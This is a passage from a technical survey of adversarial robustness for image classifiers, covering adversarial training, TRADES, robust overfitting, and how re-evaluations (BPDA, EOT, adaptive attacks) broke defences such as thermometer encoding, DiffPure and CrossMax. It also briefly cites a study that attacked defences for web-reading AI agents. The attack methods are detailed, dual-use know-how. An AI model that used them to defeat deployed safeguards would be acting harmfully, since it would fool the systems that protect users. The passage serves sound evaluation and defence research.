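Here E is the average over training images x with labels y. The attacker solves the inner maximization, while the defender solves the outer minimization. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM images in 2014. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues built their method on the min-max objective and used PGD for the inner maximization.

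Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training relies on a short attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical set-up for small networks on CIFAR-10, in which one training step goes as follows.

1. The training program draws a batch of 128 images.
2. It holds the weights fixed and attacks each image with PGD, taking ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
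3. It runs the perturbed images through the network and computes the loss with the original labels. A perturbed dog still counts as a dog.
4. It computes how this loss depends on the weights and moves them slightly in the direction that lowers it.
5. It discards the perturbed images. When the same photograph comes up again, the program attacks it afresh, because the weights have changed.

The weight update treats δ as a constant, although the worst perturbation also depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when δ exactly maximizes the loss and the loss is smooth. PGD only approximately maximizes the loss, so the theorem supports using the shortcut for real networks but doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

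*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the computation for a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times that for an ordinary step. The attacks are repeated throughout training because a network trained on a fixed set of perturbed images could simply learn those perturbations. Hosseini and colleagues put their detector through 25 rounds of attack and retraining, and a new attack still defeated it. By comparison, adversarial training that makes a hundred passes through the CIFAR-10 training images in batches of 128 goes through about 39,000 rounds.

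With this set-up, Gonçalves and colleagues trained an 18-layer network that classified 85.0% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy was 57.0% under FGSM, 49.1% under 20 steps of PGD and 44.3% under AutoAttack.

### What training does to a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact formula. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and call y(w·x + b) the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can shift a linear score by at most ε‖w‖₁, so in the worst case the margin falls to

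y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁.

The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), falls as the margin grows. The perturbation with the smallest margin therefore has the largest loss, and adversarial training minimises the average of

log( 1 + exp( −[ y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁ ] ) ).

Every image loses the same amount of margin, ε‖w‖₁, so the training program doesn't have to run an attack. The formula resembles L1 regularization, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep weights small. But Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that adversarial training subtracts the term from the margin before computing the loss, so the term matters less for images with a larger margin.

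In the earlier example, the two invented features A and B have class averages of ±1 and ±0.1. Ordinary training gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 40, so a typical positive input has a margin of 1 + 4 = 5. An attacker who can change each feature by ε = 0.2 lowers the margin by 0.2 × 41 = 8.2, to −3.2, and the model then mislabels the input.

Adversarial training at the same budget sets the weight of B to zero. The attacker can move B by 0.2, twice its average, so any weight on B would let the attack remove more margin than B adds. If A has a weight of 1, the typical input now has a margin of 1, and the attack lowers it only to 0.8.

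| Training | Weights of A and B | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 and 40 | 98.7% | 7.6% |
| Adversarial | 1 and 0 | 84.1% | 78.8% |

B is what Ilyas and colleagues called a useful but non-robust feature, and adversarial training has made the classifier ignore it. Real networks also lose clean accuracy under adversarial training. How much the classifier gives up depends on the attacker's budget. At ε = 0.05, the attacker can only halve the average of B, and training keeps the feature but roughly halves its weight relative to A.

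For a network, gradients again take the place of w. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, give the corresponding estimate of the distance from an image to the decision boundary. Let Z_y be the logit of the correct class and Z_z that of its strongest rival. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the distance is about

(Z_y − Z_z) / ‖∇Z_y − ∇Z_z‖₁.

Suppose the correct class leads by 4 and the ℓ1 norm in the denominator is 200. The boundary is then about 0.02 away, or five levels out of 255, so an attack with a budget of eight levels should succeed. To move the boundary beyond that budget, training has to raise the lead above 6.3, bring the norm below 127.5, or combine smaller changes to both.

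Some methods put this estimate directly into the loss and skip the attack. The simplest one that Brooks and colleagues examined penalises any image whose estimated distance is below a chosen minimum. To save computation, it treats the denominator as a constant when updating the weights, so it widens the lead but does not directly shrink the gradients. The estimate also ignores how the gradients change between the image and the edge of the budget, whereas PGD recomputes them at each step.

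### TRADES

The plain objective trains only on perturbed images. In 2019 Hongyang Zhang and others proposed a loss called TRADES, which treats accuracy and stability separately:

L(x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, p(x) is the list of probabilities the network assigns to the classes, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ(x) log( pᵢ(x) / pᵢ(x + δ) ). It is zero when the two lists are identical and grows as they become more different. The number β sets how much weight stability gets relative to the ordinary loss.

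A two-class classifier might give the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed one. The first term of the loss is then −log 0.9, about 0.11, and the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4), about 0.23. With β = 5, the total is about 1.24, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the change in the probabilities. The divergence doesn't involve the correct label, so the loss penalizes a change in the network's output whether or not its original prediction was right.

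On RobustBench, the original TRADES network has a robust accuracy of 53.08% and a clean accuracy of 84.92%. The network of Mądry and colleagues, which has the same architecture, has a robust accuracy of 44.04% and a clean accuracy of 87.14%. When training stops also makes a large difference, so the nine-point gain in robust accuracy cannot all be credited to the new loss.

Putting more weight on stability doesn't always increase robustness. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), raising β, the weight on stability, from 3 to 6 lowered a vision transformer's clean accuracy from 94.35% to 93.07% and its robust accuracy from 71.31% to 70.69%. For the convolutional networks that researchers usually train on CIFAR-10, earlier work had found that a β of 5 worked best.

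### Catastrophic overfitting

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack, so using one attack step instead of ten makes training faster. Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter showed in 2020 that a single step can work. They trained a small network with FGSM from a random starting point, and it has a robust accuracy of 43.21% on RobustBench, close to that of Mądry and colleagues' much larger network.

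One-step adversarial training sometimes collapses. Within a few passes through the data, accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero, while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting.

Training has lowered the network's loss without making it robust. FGSM always uses the full perturbation budget, so training penalises the network only for its loss at that size. Suppose the loss is 0.3 on the clean image, 6 at a perturbation of 4/255 and 0.2 at the full 8/255. One-step training uses only the 0.2, so it leaves the peak at 4/255 uncorrected. PGD moves in steps of 2/255 and finds that peak. This is gradient masking as an unintended result of training. The gradient at the clean image no longer leads to the perturbations that work.

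The cheapest precaution is to run PGD on a few training images at regular intervals and go back to earlier weights if accuracy suddenly drops. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion dealt with the cause instead. They added a penalty,

1 − cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ),

where η is random noise within the budget and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The penalty is zero if they point the same way. It keeps the loss close to linear around each image, and where the loss is linear a single step finds the true maximum. Their network reached 43.93% on RobustBench.

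Another solution is to save the stronger attack for the end. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 4/255, first for 200 epochs (passes through the data) on small images with a one-step attack, then for 20 epochs on full-size images with a three-step attack. Its accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 52.5%, the same as with three steps throughout, but the first stage took half as much computation as it would have with three steps. With one step in both stages, accuracy was 50.6%, so it did not collapse even then. The smaller budget probably helped, because the loss is closer to linear within it.

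### Robust overfitting

The other common failure develops more slowly and also affects training with strong attacks. In 2020 Rice, Wong and Kolter found that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training, typically soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates. It then declines for the rest of training, even as robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. The problem is much milder in ordinary training, which practitioners often continue until the training loss is close to zero.

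During adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test examples can peak and then fall as training continues. "Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning" (2020) called this robust overfitting, and its simplest remedy was to stop training at the peak. Early stopping alone matched the gains reported for almost all the newer training methods of the time, including TRADES. This makes pre-2020 comparisons of training methods hard to interpret.

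Better training has reduced the decline, but networks still resist attacks on their training images far better than attacks on new ones. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) attacked one of the best CIFAR-10 networks with the cross-entropy part of AutoAttack. Under this attack, the network classified 93.4% of training images correctly but only 73.9% of test images. On clean images the gap was much smaller, with 99.2% and 93.3% classified correctly.

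Several remedies are now standard:

- **Early stopping.** Zekai Wang and others, whose 2023 recipe many later networks follow, set aside 1,024 training images, attacked them after every epoch with 40 steps of PGD, and kept the weights that did best.
- **Weight averaging.** Alongside the weights θ, the program keeps a running average and updates it after every step to 0.995 times its old value plus 0.005 times θ. The average covers roughly the last 200 updates and smooths out their fluctuations. The finished classifier uses the averaged weights.
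- **Label smoothing.** The target for a dog is no longer "dog" with probability 1. The program spreads a tenth of the probability evenly over all ten classes, which discourages extreme confidence. For Wu and colleagues, who also used tens of millions of synthetic images, smoothing raised a transformer's robust accuracy only from 70.5% to 71.1%.
- **More data.** This has had by far the largest effect.

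### Millions of synthetic images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so extra images now come from diffusion models, which generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The generator learns from the same 50,000 images, so RobustBench doesn't count its output as extra data. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of the mix of real and synthetic images by training one transformer on different shares of 50 million synthetic images and attacking it with 40 steps of PGD.

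| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

When trained only on synthetic images, the network did almost 17 points better under attack than when trained only on real ones. The effect is probably larger here than it would be for a convolutional network, because transformers need a lot of data. The low clean accuracy in the first row also suggests this. The generator probably helps, even though it was trained on no new data, because a network can't memorise how to resist attacks on images that it trains on only once or a few times.

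Bartoldson and colleagues combined all of this in the strongest conventional recipe on RobustBench. They used TRADES with β = 5, ten attack steps of 2/255, label smoothing and weight averaging. They trained a large convolutional network on 300 million different synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Image quality mattered as well as quantity, since networks trained on more realistic images reached a lower loss for the same computation.

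### Progress on CIFAR-10

The table gives RobustBench's figures for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Sven Gowal and others trained the two networks in the middle, which have the same architecture, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much synthetic images add to a convolutional network's robust accuracy.

| Network | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
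| Undefended | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry, 2017 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Gowal, 2020 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Gowal, 2021 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Zekai Wang, 2023 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson, 2024 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks has risen along with their robust accuracy since 2020, but recent ones still make more mistakes on clean images than the best undefended networks, which get 99.5% right.

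*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from RobustBench with their undefended counterparts. MeanSparse is the most robust of them on CIFAR-10, with a higher figure of 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images. It is added to a finished network, in this case that of Bartoldson and colleagues, without further training. Amini and colleagues proposed it for networks that have already been adversarially trained, and they don't expect it to help other networks.

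The method works on the numbers that enter each activation function, the simple nonlinear operation that follows a layer's weighted sums. The network computes these numbers in separate channels, each of which responds to a different pattern. One pass over the training images, which took under two minutes for two large CIFAR-10 networks, gives the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every channel. The method then replaces any value within ασ of the mean with μ and leaves the others unchanged. For a channel with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.4, setting α = 0.25 turns every value from 0.4 to 0.6 into 0.5 and leaves 0.7 unchanged.

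The idea is that values near the mean are so common that they carry little information about the class, but an attacker can still exploit small changes in them. On one network, setting α to 0.25 barely changed clean accuracy and raised accuracy under the cross-entropy attack from 73.9% to 74.7%. At α = 0.5, the operation removed too much, and accuracy under attack fell to 72.4%.

However, the operation also disrupts gradient-based attacks. Its output is constant within the band around the mean, so the gradient there is zero and gives the attack no information. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this gradient masking, but they report that most of the gain remained under black-box attacks and an adaptive attack of their own.

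RobustBench's evaluation contradicts the gains reported for MeanSparse. In a stronger adaptive attack, the attacker keeps MeanSparse's real operation when running the image through the network but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This attack lowered accuracy with MeanSparse from 75.28% to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the same network without it. On a second CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, compared with 71.07% without MeanSparse. The gain also reversed on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where accuracy was 42.25% with MeanSparse and 42.66% without. The reversal in all three comparisons is good evidence that the apparent gain came from masked gradients, and RobustBench accordingly ranks the plain network of Bartoldson and colleagues first.

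### Newer CIFAR-10 results

Two results outside the RobustBench ranking are higher. Wu and colleagues trained a large vision transformer that reached 74.97% under AutoAttack, with a clean accuracy of 95.76%. It has about as many parameters as the largest networks of 2023, and much of the gain came from longer training. Its robust accuracy was 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and reached the final figure after 10,000. The model is a standard transformer with the usual TRADES training, so nothing in its design suggests masked gradients. This makes it the most credible candidate for the current record.

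Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports 76.4% accuracy on attacked images and 91.9% on clean ones. He took the network of Bartoldson and colleagues and changed how it chooses a label. An ordinary final layer multiplies the features by a list of weights for each class. Wang's version picks the class whose prototype, or typical example, is closest to the features in Euclidean distance. Each prototype blends an average over the training data with an average over the batch of test images, which the original final layer first sorts into classes.

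The sorting puts each image entirely in one class or another, so small changes in the input can shift a prototype suddenly and mislead gradient-based attacks. Wang acknowledges this and attacks two smoother stand-ins for the network, then transfers the perturbations and adds the gradient-free Square Attack. This is a serious attempt at a fair test, but a transferred perturbation is usually weaker than one computed on the target itself. The gain is also only 2.3 points, from the original network's 74.1% in Wang's own tests to 76.4%. A better attack erased MeanSparse's gain of 1.6 points, so the 76.4% needs an independent check before it counts as a record.

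### ImageNet

The highest robust accuracy on ImageNet is 71.0% at 4/255, with a clean accuracy of 83.9%. Wang and colleagues reached it in 2024, when the previous best was 59.6%. MeanSparse later claimed 62.1% for an older network. Wang and colleagues' model has about a billion parameters and was trained on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. The pictures have no class labels, so the training matched each perturbed image to its caption, using an already trained text model that turns captions into lists of numbers. Training at this scale was feasible because the first stage used smaller images and weaker attacks. They estimate that full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times the computation.

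The network was trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations, but it also resisted other kinds. It classified 70.4% of images correctly under an ℓ2 budget of 2 and 46.7% under an ℓ1 budget of 75, which limits the sum of all changes. Both results were about 13 points above the previous best for networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. The 71.0% can't be compared directly with the CIFAR-10 figures, because the budget is half as large and there are a hundred times as many classes.

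### What the remaining attacks look like

A robust accuracy of 74% means that about one image in four is either already misclassified or can be perturbed so that it is. The perturbations that succeed differ from those that fool an ordinary network. Mądry and colleagues' transfer test showed that noise computed on an ordinary network hardly affects an adversarially trained one. The attacker has to target the patterns that the adversarially trained network uses, which are much closer to what people see.

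In 2018, Dimitris Tsipras and others gave the attacker a very large budget. Against an ordinary network, the altered picture looked like the original under heavy noise. Against an adversarially trained one, it took on visible features of the new class. At 8/255 the changes are much fainter, but they can still mislead a person. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. From this small study, they estimate that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of attacked test images. In one example, people no longer agreed that an altered image of a horse showed a horse.

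If that estimate is right, more than a third of the attack images that fool the network would also fool people. The low resolution of CIFAR-10 makes people easier to fool, since a thumbnail of a horse may already be ambiguous. But Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments by Guy Gaziv and others in which perturbations also fooled people on sharp ImageNet photographs, and did so more often if the attacker had computed them on a robust network. Perturbations from ordinary networks have fooled people too, though only when people had very little time to look.

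*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examines 21 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. As its title states, a robust network does not necessarily sort images as people do.

### Whether detectors still catch them

The two-feature example suggests that a successful attack on an adversarially trained classifier should be harder to detect. An attack on the ordinary classifier only had to change B, but the changed B no longer matched A, which gave the input a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4. Only about 13% of clean inputs have a distance that large.

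The trained classifier uses only A, which the attacker can move by at most 0.2, so the attack works only on inputs that were already close to the boundary. For example, lowering both features by 0.2 moves an input from A = 0.1 and B = 0.1 to A = −0.1 and B = −0.1. B is now exactly average for the negative class, and A is less than one standard deviation from its average. The squared distance is 0.81, and about two-thirds of clean inputs are at least that far out, so a detector based on this distance can hardly tell the attacked input from a clean one.

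Real features are not independent, and real detectors use many more signals, so the example can only suggest the direction of the effect. The high detection rates for conventional attacks don't answer the question for adversarially trained networks. Lorenz and colleagues, for example, tested their frequency detector on attacks against a network without adversarial training. A direct test would run the same detector on images that still fool an adversarially trained network and on clean images that the network also gets wrong, then compare the scores. The clean images are needed because an input near the decision boundary may score as unusual even if nobody has tampered with it.

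## Checking whether measured robustness is real

MeanSparse appeared to raise robust accuracy until RobustBench attacked it with better gradients. Other robust-accuracy figures may also be too high, because when every attack on an image fails, either no perturbation within the budget changes the model's prediction or the attacks missed one that does.

A model's true robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within that budget. An attack can miss the smallest perturbation that causes an error, so the robust accuracy measured with it is an upper bound on the true figure. Suppose the smallest successful perturbations for four images are 2, 5, 9 and 12 colour levels. At a budget of eight levels, true robust accuracy is 50%. If an attack finds perturbations of 3, 10, 11 and 15 levels instead, measured robust accuracy is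 75%.

As Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a defender has to show that no attack can work, because an attacker needs only one that does. Certified defences do this by proving a lower bound on robust accuracy, but the only evidence for other defences is that the attacks tried against them have failed.

### Gradient masking and how attackers get round it

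An attack may fail because the gradient is useless, even though the classifier is easy to fool. This is called gradient masking. For example, thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each colour value with a row of 0s and 1s, where the k-th entry is 1 if the colour exceeds k/10. A value of 0.68 becomes 1111110000. Raising it to 0.69 doesn't change the encoding, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But a budget of 8/255 also allows 0.71, which changes the seventh entry to 1, so the attacker can still alter the network's input.

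The defence's designers knew that ordinary PGD would not work, so they built a special attack for encoded images, which left accuracy at 50% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 0% with a technique they call backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA:

1. The attacker runs the image through the real defence, including the encoding, and computes the loss.
2. To compute the gradient, the attacker replaces each on-off step with a ramp that rises smoothly with the colour value.
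3. The attacker takes a PGD step along this gradient and repeats the process.

The smooth substitute makes each gradient slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps than usual. It should be used only to compute gradients. Using it in the forward pass too made the attack many times less effective, because the attack then targeted a different model from the one being tested. RobustBench's attack on MeanSparse used the same method.

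If a defence barely changes the image, as with JPEG compression, the attacker can ignore the defence when computing the gradient. If g is the compression and f the classifier, then g(x) ≈ x, so the gradient of f(g(x)) is roughly the gradient of f evaluated at g(x).

Randomness also disrupts gradient attacks. Stochastic activation pruning switches off randomly chosen neurons each time the network runs, so each run gives a different gradient. Suppose the gradient for a certain pixel averages 1 across runs, and the values from single runs are normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of 3. A single run then gives the correct sign only 63% of the time. Averaging ten runs gives the correct sign 85% of the time, and averaging 100 runs gives it nearly always. This technique is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

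Activation pruning was originally tested with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step, fixed a numerical instability, and reduced accuracy to 0% with perturbations of up to 8/255. Another defence resized each ImageNet picture at random and padded it with blank pixels. Its designers' strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%, and they dismissed averaging over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over random choices, reduced accuracy to 0%, even though an attack counted as successful only if it worked in all ten trials.

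A third problem is that the gradient can vanish or explode as it passes back through a very long computation. PixelDefend used a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby before classifying it. Its designers considered a full gradient attack impractical and reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient with BPDA and reduced the accuracy to 9%.

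Attackers can also avoid the defended model's gradients by transferring perturbations from another model or by trying random changes and keeping those that help. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for this purpose. These methods can expose gradient masking, but they are usually weaker than a good gradient attack, so their failure doesn't rule out masking. The full AutoAttack suite can't rule it out either, because its fixed set of attacks doesn't identify which part of a new defence needs a substitute gradient.

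### Signs that an attack is too weak

Some results are impossible for an attack at full strength. Athalye and colleagues list five that should make a reader suspicious:

- **A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.** The iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- **A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.** A thermometer-encoded network with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% under perturbations transferred from another model.
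- **An unlimited budget leaves some accuracy.** At 255/255 the attacker can replace the picture with any other, so accuracy should be zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning in vote counting, still measured 16% on one network under an iterative attack.
- **Random sampling succeeds where gradients fail.** If 100,000 random points within the budget include an adversarial example that PGD missed, PGD isn't working properly.
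- **A larger budget doesn't help.** Success should rise clearly as the budget grows.

A defence can mask gradients without showing any of these signs. Masking can also occur without non-differentiable operations. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong masking in a fully differentiable model.

Evaluators can also run the attack for longer. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web pages, and continued its attack to 180 steps on 20 of them. Accuracy fell by another 2.5 points for one defence and 15 points for another, so the shorter attack had made the defences look more robust than they were. Raising the noise budget to 128/255 reduced accuracy to 30% and 35%. This shows that the attack benefits from a larger budget, though an attack with no limit on the noise should reduce accuracy to zero.

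### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand white-box attacks, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the team's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The partly broken defence was Defense-GAN, which works much like PixelDefend. The attack on it succeeded 45% of the time on handwritten digits.

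The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues. The other claimed only 16% accuracy against perturbations of about 4/255.

Researchers responded by testing their defences more carefully. They had tested almost none of the defences published by 2017 against an adaptive attack, but they tested a third of those published in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then chose thirteen recent defences from major conferences, including Roth's noise test, and broke every one. In most cases the defended classifier was no more robust than an ordinary one.

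The successful attacks needed no new techniques. Many designers had tested their defence with an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier one, without adjusting the attack to suit the new defence. Others had chosen a loss that didn't measure whether the attack succeeded. For example, an attack may try to move an image's features as far as possible from their original values. Even a perfect optimiser could fail with this loss, because features can move a long way without changing the predicted class.

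One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, was designed to mask gradients. Each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. If a layer computes 3.0, 2.1, 2.0 and 0.5, and k is 2, it passes on 3.0 and 2.1. A tiny change to the image that raises the third value to 2.2 sets the second to zero, so the output jumps. The gradient describes the network only up to the next jump, which may be very close. Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying several optimisers on defences like this, including ones that use only the model's output scores.

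They also found that adding a defence to adversarial training often made the network less robust than adversarial training alone. For example, the thermometer-encoded network's accuracy fell from 80% to 30% under BPDA, while the plain adversarially trained network stood at 47% in the same study. The designers had trained the encoded network against their own weak attack, so it had not learned to withstand a stronger one.

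### Why adversarial training held up

Since 2017, better attacks have lowered the measured robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network only from 45.8% to 44.04%, while reducing that of many other defences to zero.

One likely reason is that adversarial training produces an ordinary differentiable network with no added components. Athalye and colleagues found that gradient attacks on it worked properly, succeeding on some images and failing on others. Mądry and colleagues had also checked for all five warning signs.

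Training with multi-step PGD also helps prevent gradient masking, because it penalises high losses wherever PGD finds them within the perturbation budget. These include the high losses that one-step training misses in catastrophic overfitting.

Testing a network with the same kind of attack that trained it is somewhat circular, because a very different search might find perturbations that both PGD and the training missed. The small decline since 2017 is good evidence that few such perturbations exist for this network, since AutoAttack includes methods that work quite differently from PGD. It is much weaker evidence about a newly published network that only its designers have attacked.

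### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere", which seemed to make networks robust without adversarial training. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise and gives them all to the network together. Small classifiers attached to different layers each score the classes, and an operation called CrossMax combines their scores:

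1. It arranges the scores in a table with a row for each layer and a column for each class.
2. It subtracts each row's largest value from that row, then each column's largest value from that column.
3. For each class, it outputs the third-highest value in the column.

The defence is meant to stop a single fooled layer from deciding the label. When an attacker altered a blank image to push the network towards "cat", the image took on cat-like features, which is unusual but also happens with adversarially trained networks. This suggested that the gradients were useful and the robustness was real.

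In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with the published code and attacked 100 test images at 8/255. AutoAttack and PGD are separate attacks, and each row below PGD adds a change to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
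| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

CrossMax caused much of the masking, plausibly because each class's final score depends on only a few of the layers' scores, and a small change in the image can alter which ones count. For the fourth row, the attacker replaced CrossMax with a simple average of the layers' scores, so that the gradient took every layer into account. The attacker then computed perturbations on that version and transferred them to the real defence. A separately developed attack left 13.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and using the more successful of the two attacks on each image lowered it to 10.9%.

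The designers had reported up to 72% on CIFAR-10 with larger models that they didn't release, so the re-evaluation doesn't measure those models directly. But because the masking comes from the design, the 72% figure would need a new test before anyone relied on it.

Two existing checks would have revealed the problem. A plot of the loss around an image showed sharp spikes, and the plot became much smoother when Zhang and colleagues fixed the random noise. They also ran a unit test for attacks, which keeps the defended network but retrains its last layer so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. A strong enough attack should find one for every image, but the attack from the original evaluation succeeded on only 60% of them.

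The re-evaluation also had an error, which Fort found. An early version applied several attacks in sequence and measured each budget from the previous attack's output instead of from the clean image, so after k attacks a perturbation could be k times too large. An attack's result is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if its perturbations stay within the budget, so for the corrected version the researchers saved the images and checked them with a separate program.

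### Diffusion-based purification

Purification is meant to remove the perturbation before the classifier receives the image. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known modern version. DiffPure adds enough random noise to the image to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the random noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it.

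DiffPure is hard to test for all the reasons earlier defences were, since it is random and its computation is very long. Ignoring the purifier when computing the gradient doesn't work well. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that this shortcut suits blurring and JPEG compression, which leave clean images nearly unchanged, whereas diffusion purifiers alter even clean images considerably.

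Computing exact gradients through a diffusion purifier requires the intermediate results of dozens of denoising steps, which may not fit in memory. Attackers can store a few of these results and recompute the rest. *ADBM* (2024) did this with 200 PGD steps, averaging over 20 random draws at each step. Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 45.83%, compared with 71.29% in the original evaluation and 51.13% in a 2023 re-test. *DiffAttack* (2023) had measured a similar drop, from 70.64% to 46.88%. AutoAttack would have missed much of this weakness, because it succeeded less often against diffusion purifiers than PGD with averaging did, according to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023).

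Even 46% may be too generous, because a random defence gives the attacker a new chance with every submission. If a perturbed image fools the system with probability q each time, an attacker who submits it m times succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

If an adversarial image has a q = 0.2 chance of fooling the defence each time it is submitted, the chance that at least one of ten submissions succeeds is 89%. A test that purifies each image once would count the same image as robust 80% of the time. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) criticises such single-run tests. It also finds that averaging gradients over all random draws can weaken an attack, so its attack concentrates on the draws that are easiest to fool.

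Single-run tests can hide a purifier's weaknesses, and how much they hide depends on where its robustness comes from. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) investigated that source by giving the attacker the random draws in advance. It concluded that the purifiers had mostly evaded attacks through randomness and had little ability to remove the perturbation. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) add in *DiffBreak* that a gradient attack can make the diffusion model itself produce the adversarial pattern that misleads the classifier.

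Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that makes broad, smooth changes, which a denoiser tends to leave in place. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced two standard purifiers to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attack limits how different the image looks instead of keeping to a norm budget, so the result can't be compared directly with the 45.83% at 8/255. *TARO* proposes its own purifier, which did much better under the same attack, but no one has confirmed this with an independent attack yet.

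Attacking a diffusion purifier takes a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on 64 correctly classified images that took two days on two high-end graphics processors. After 100 steps, 14.1% of the images were still classified correctly by a worst-case measure. Some of the errors were probably due to chance, since a random purifier occasionally causes a clean image to be misclassified too. The computation required can discourage researchers from testing a purifier properly, but Athalye and colleagues argue that it shouldn't count as robustness. A defence that takes ten times as long to break is no more robust if the same perturbations still break it.

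### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, investigated how close AutoAttack comes to the true robust accuracy of networks without masked gradients. They used minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Such an attack returns a distance d(x) for every image, so a single run gives robust accuracy at every perturbation budget.

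They gathered seven attack methods and used an algorithm to divide a fixed number of queries among them. A query is one pass through the network, forwards or backwards. At each stage, the algorithm gave more queries to whichever attack would improve the combined result most per query. They built the resulting ensembles of attacks on 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others. The table compares the largest ensemble, which had 12,000 queries per image, with AutoAttack at the standard budgets.

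| Norm | Networks on which the ensemble did at least as well | Average robust accuracy, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
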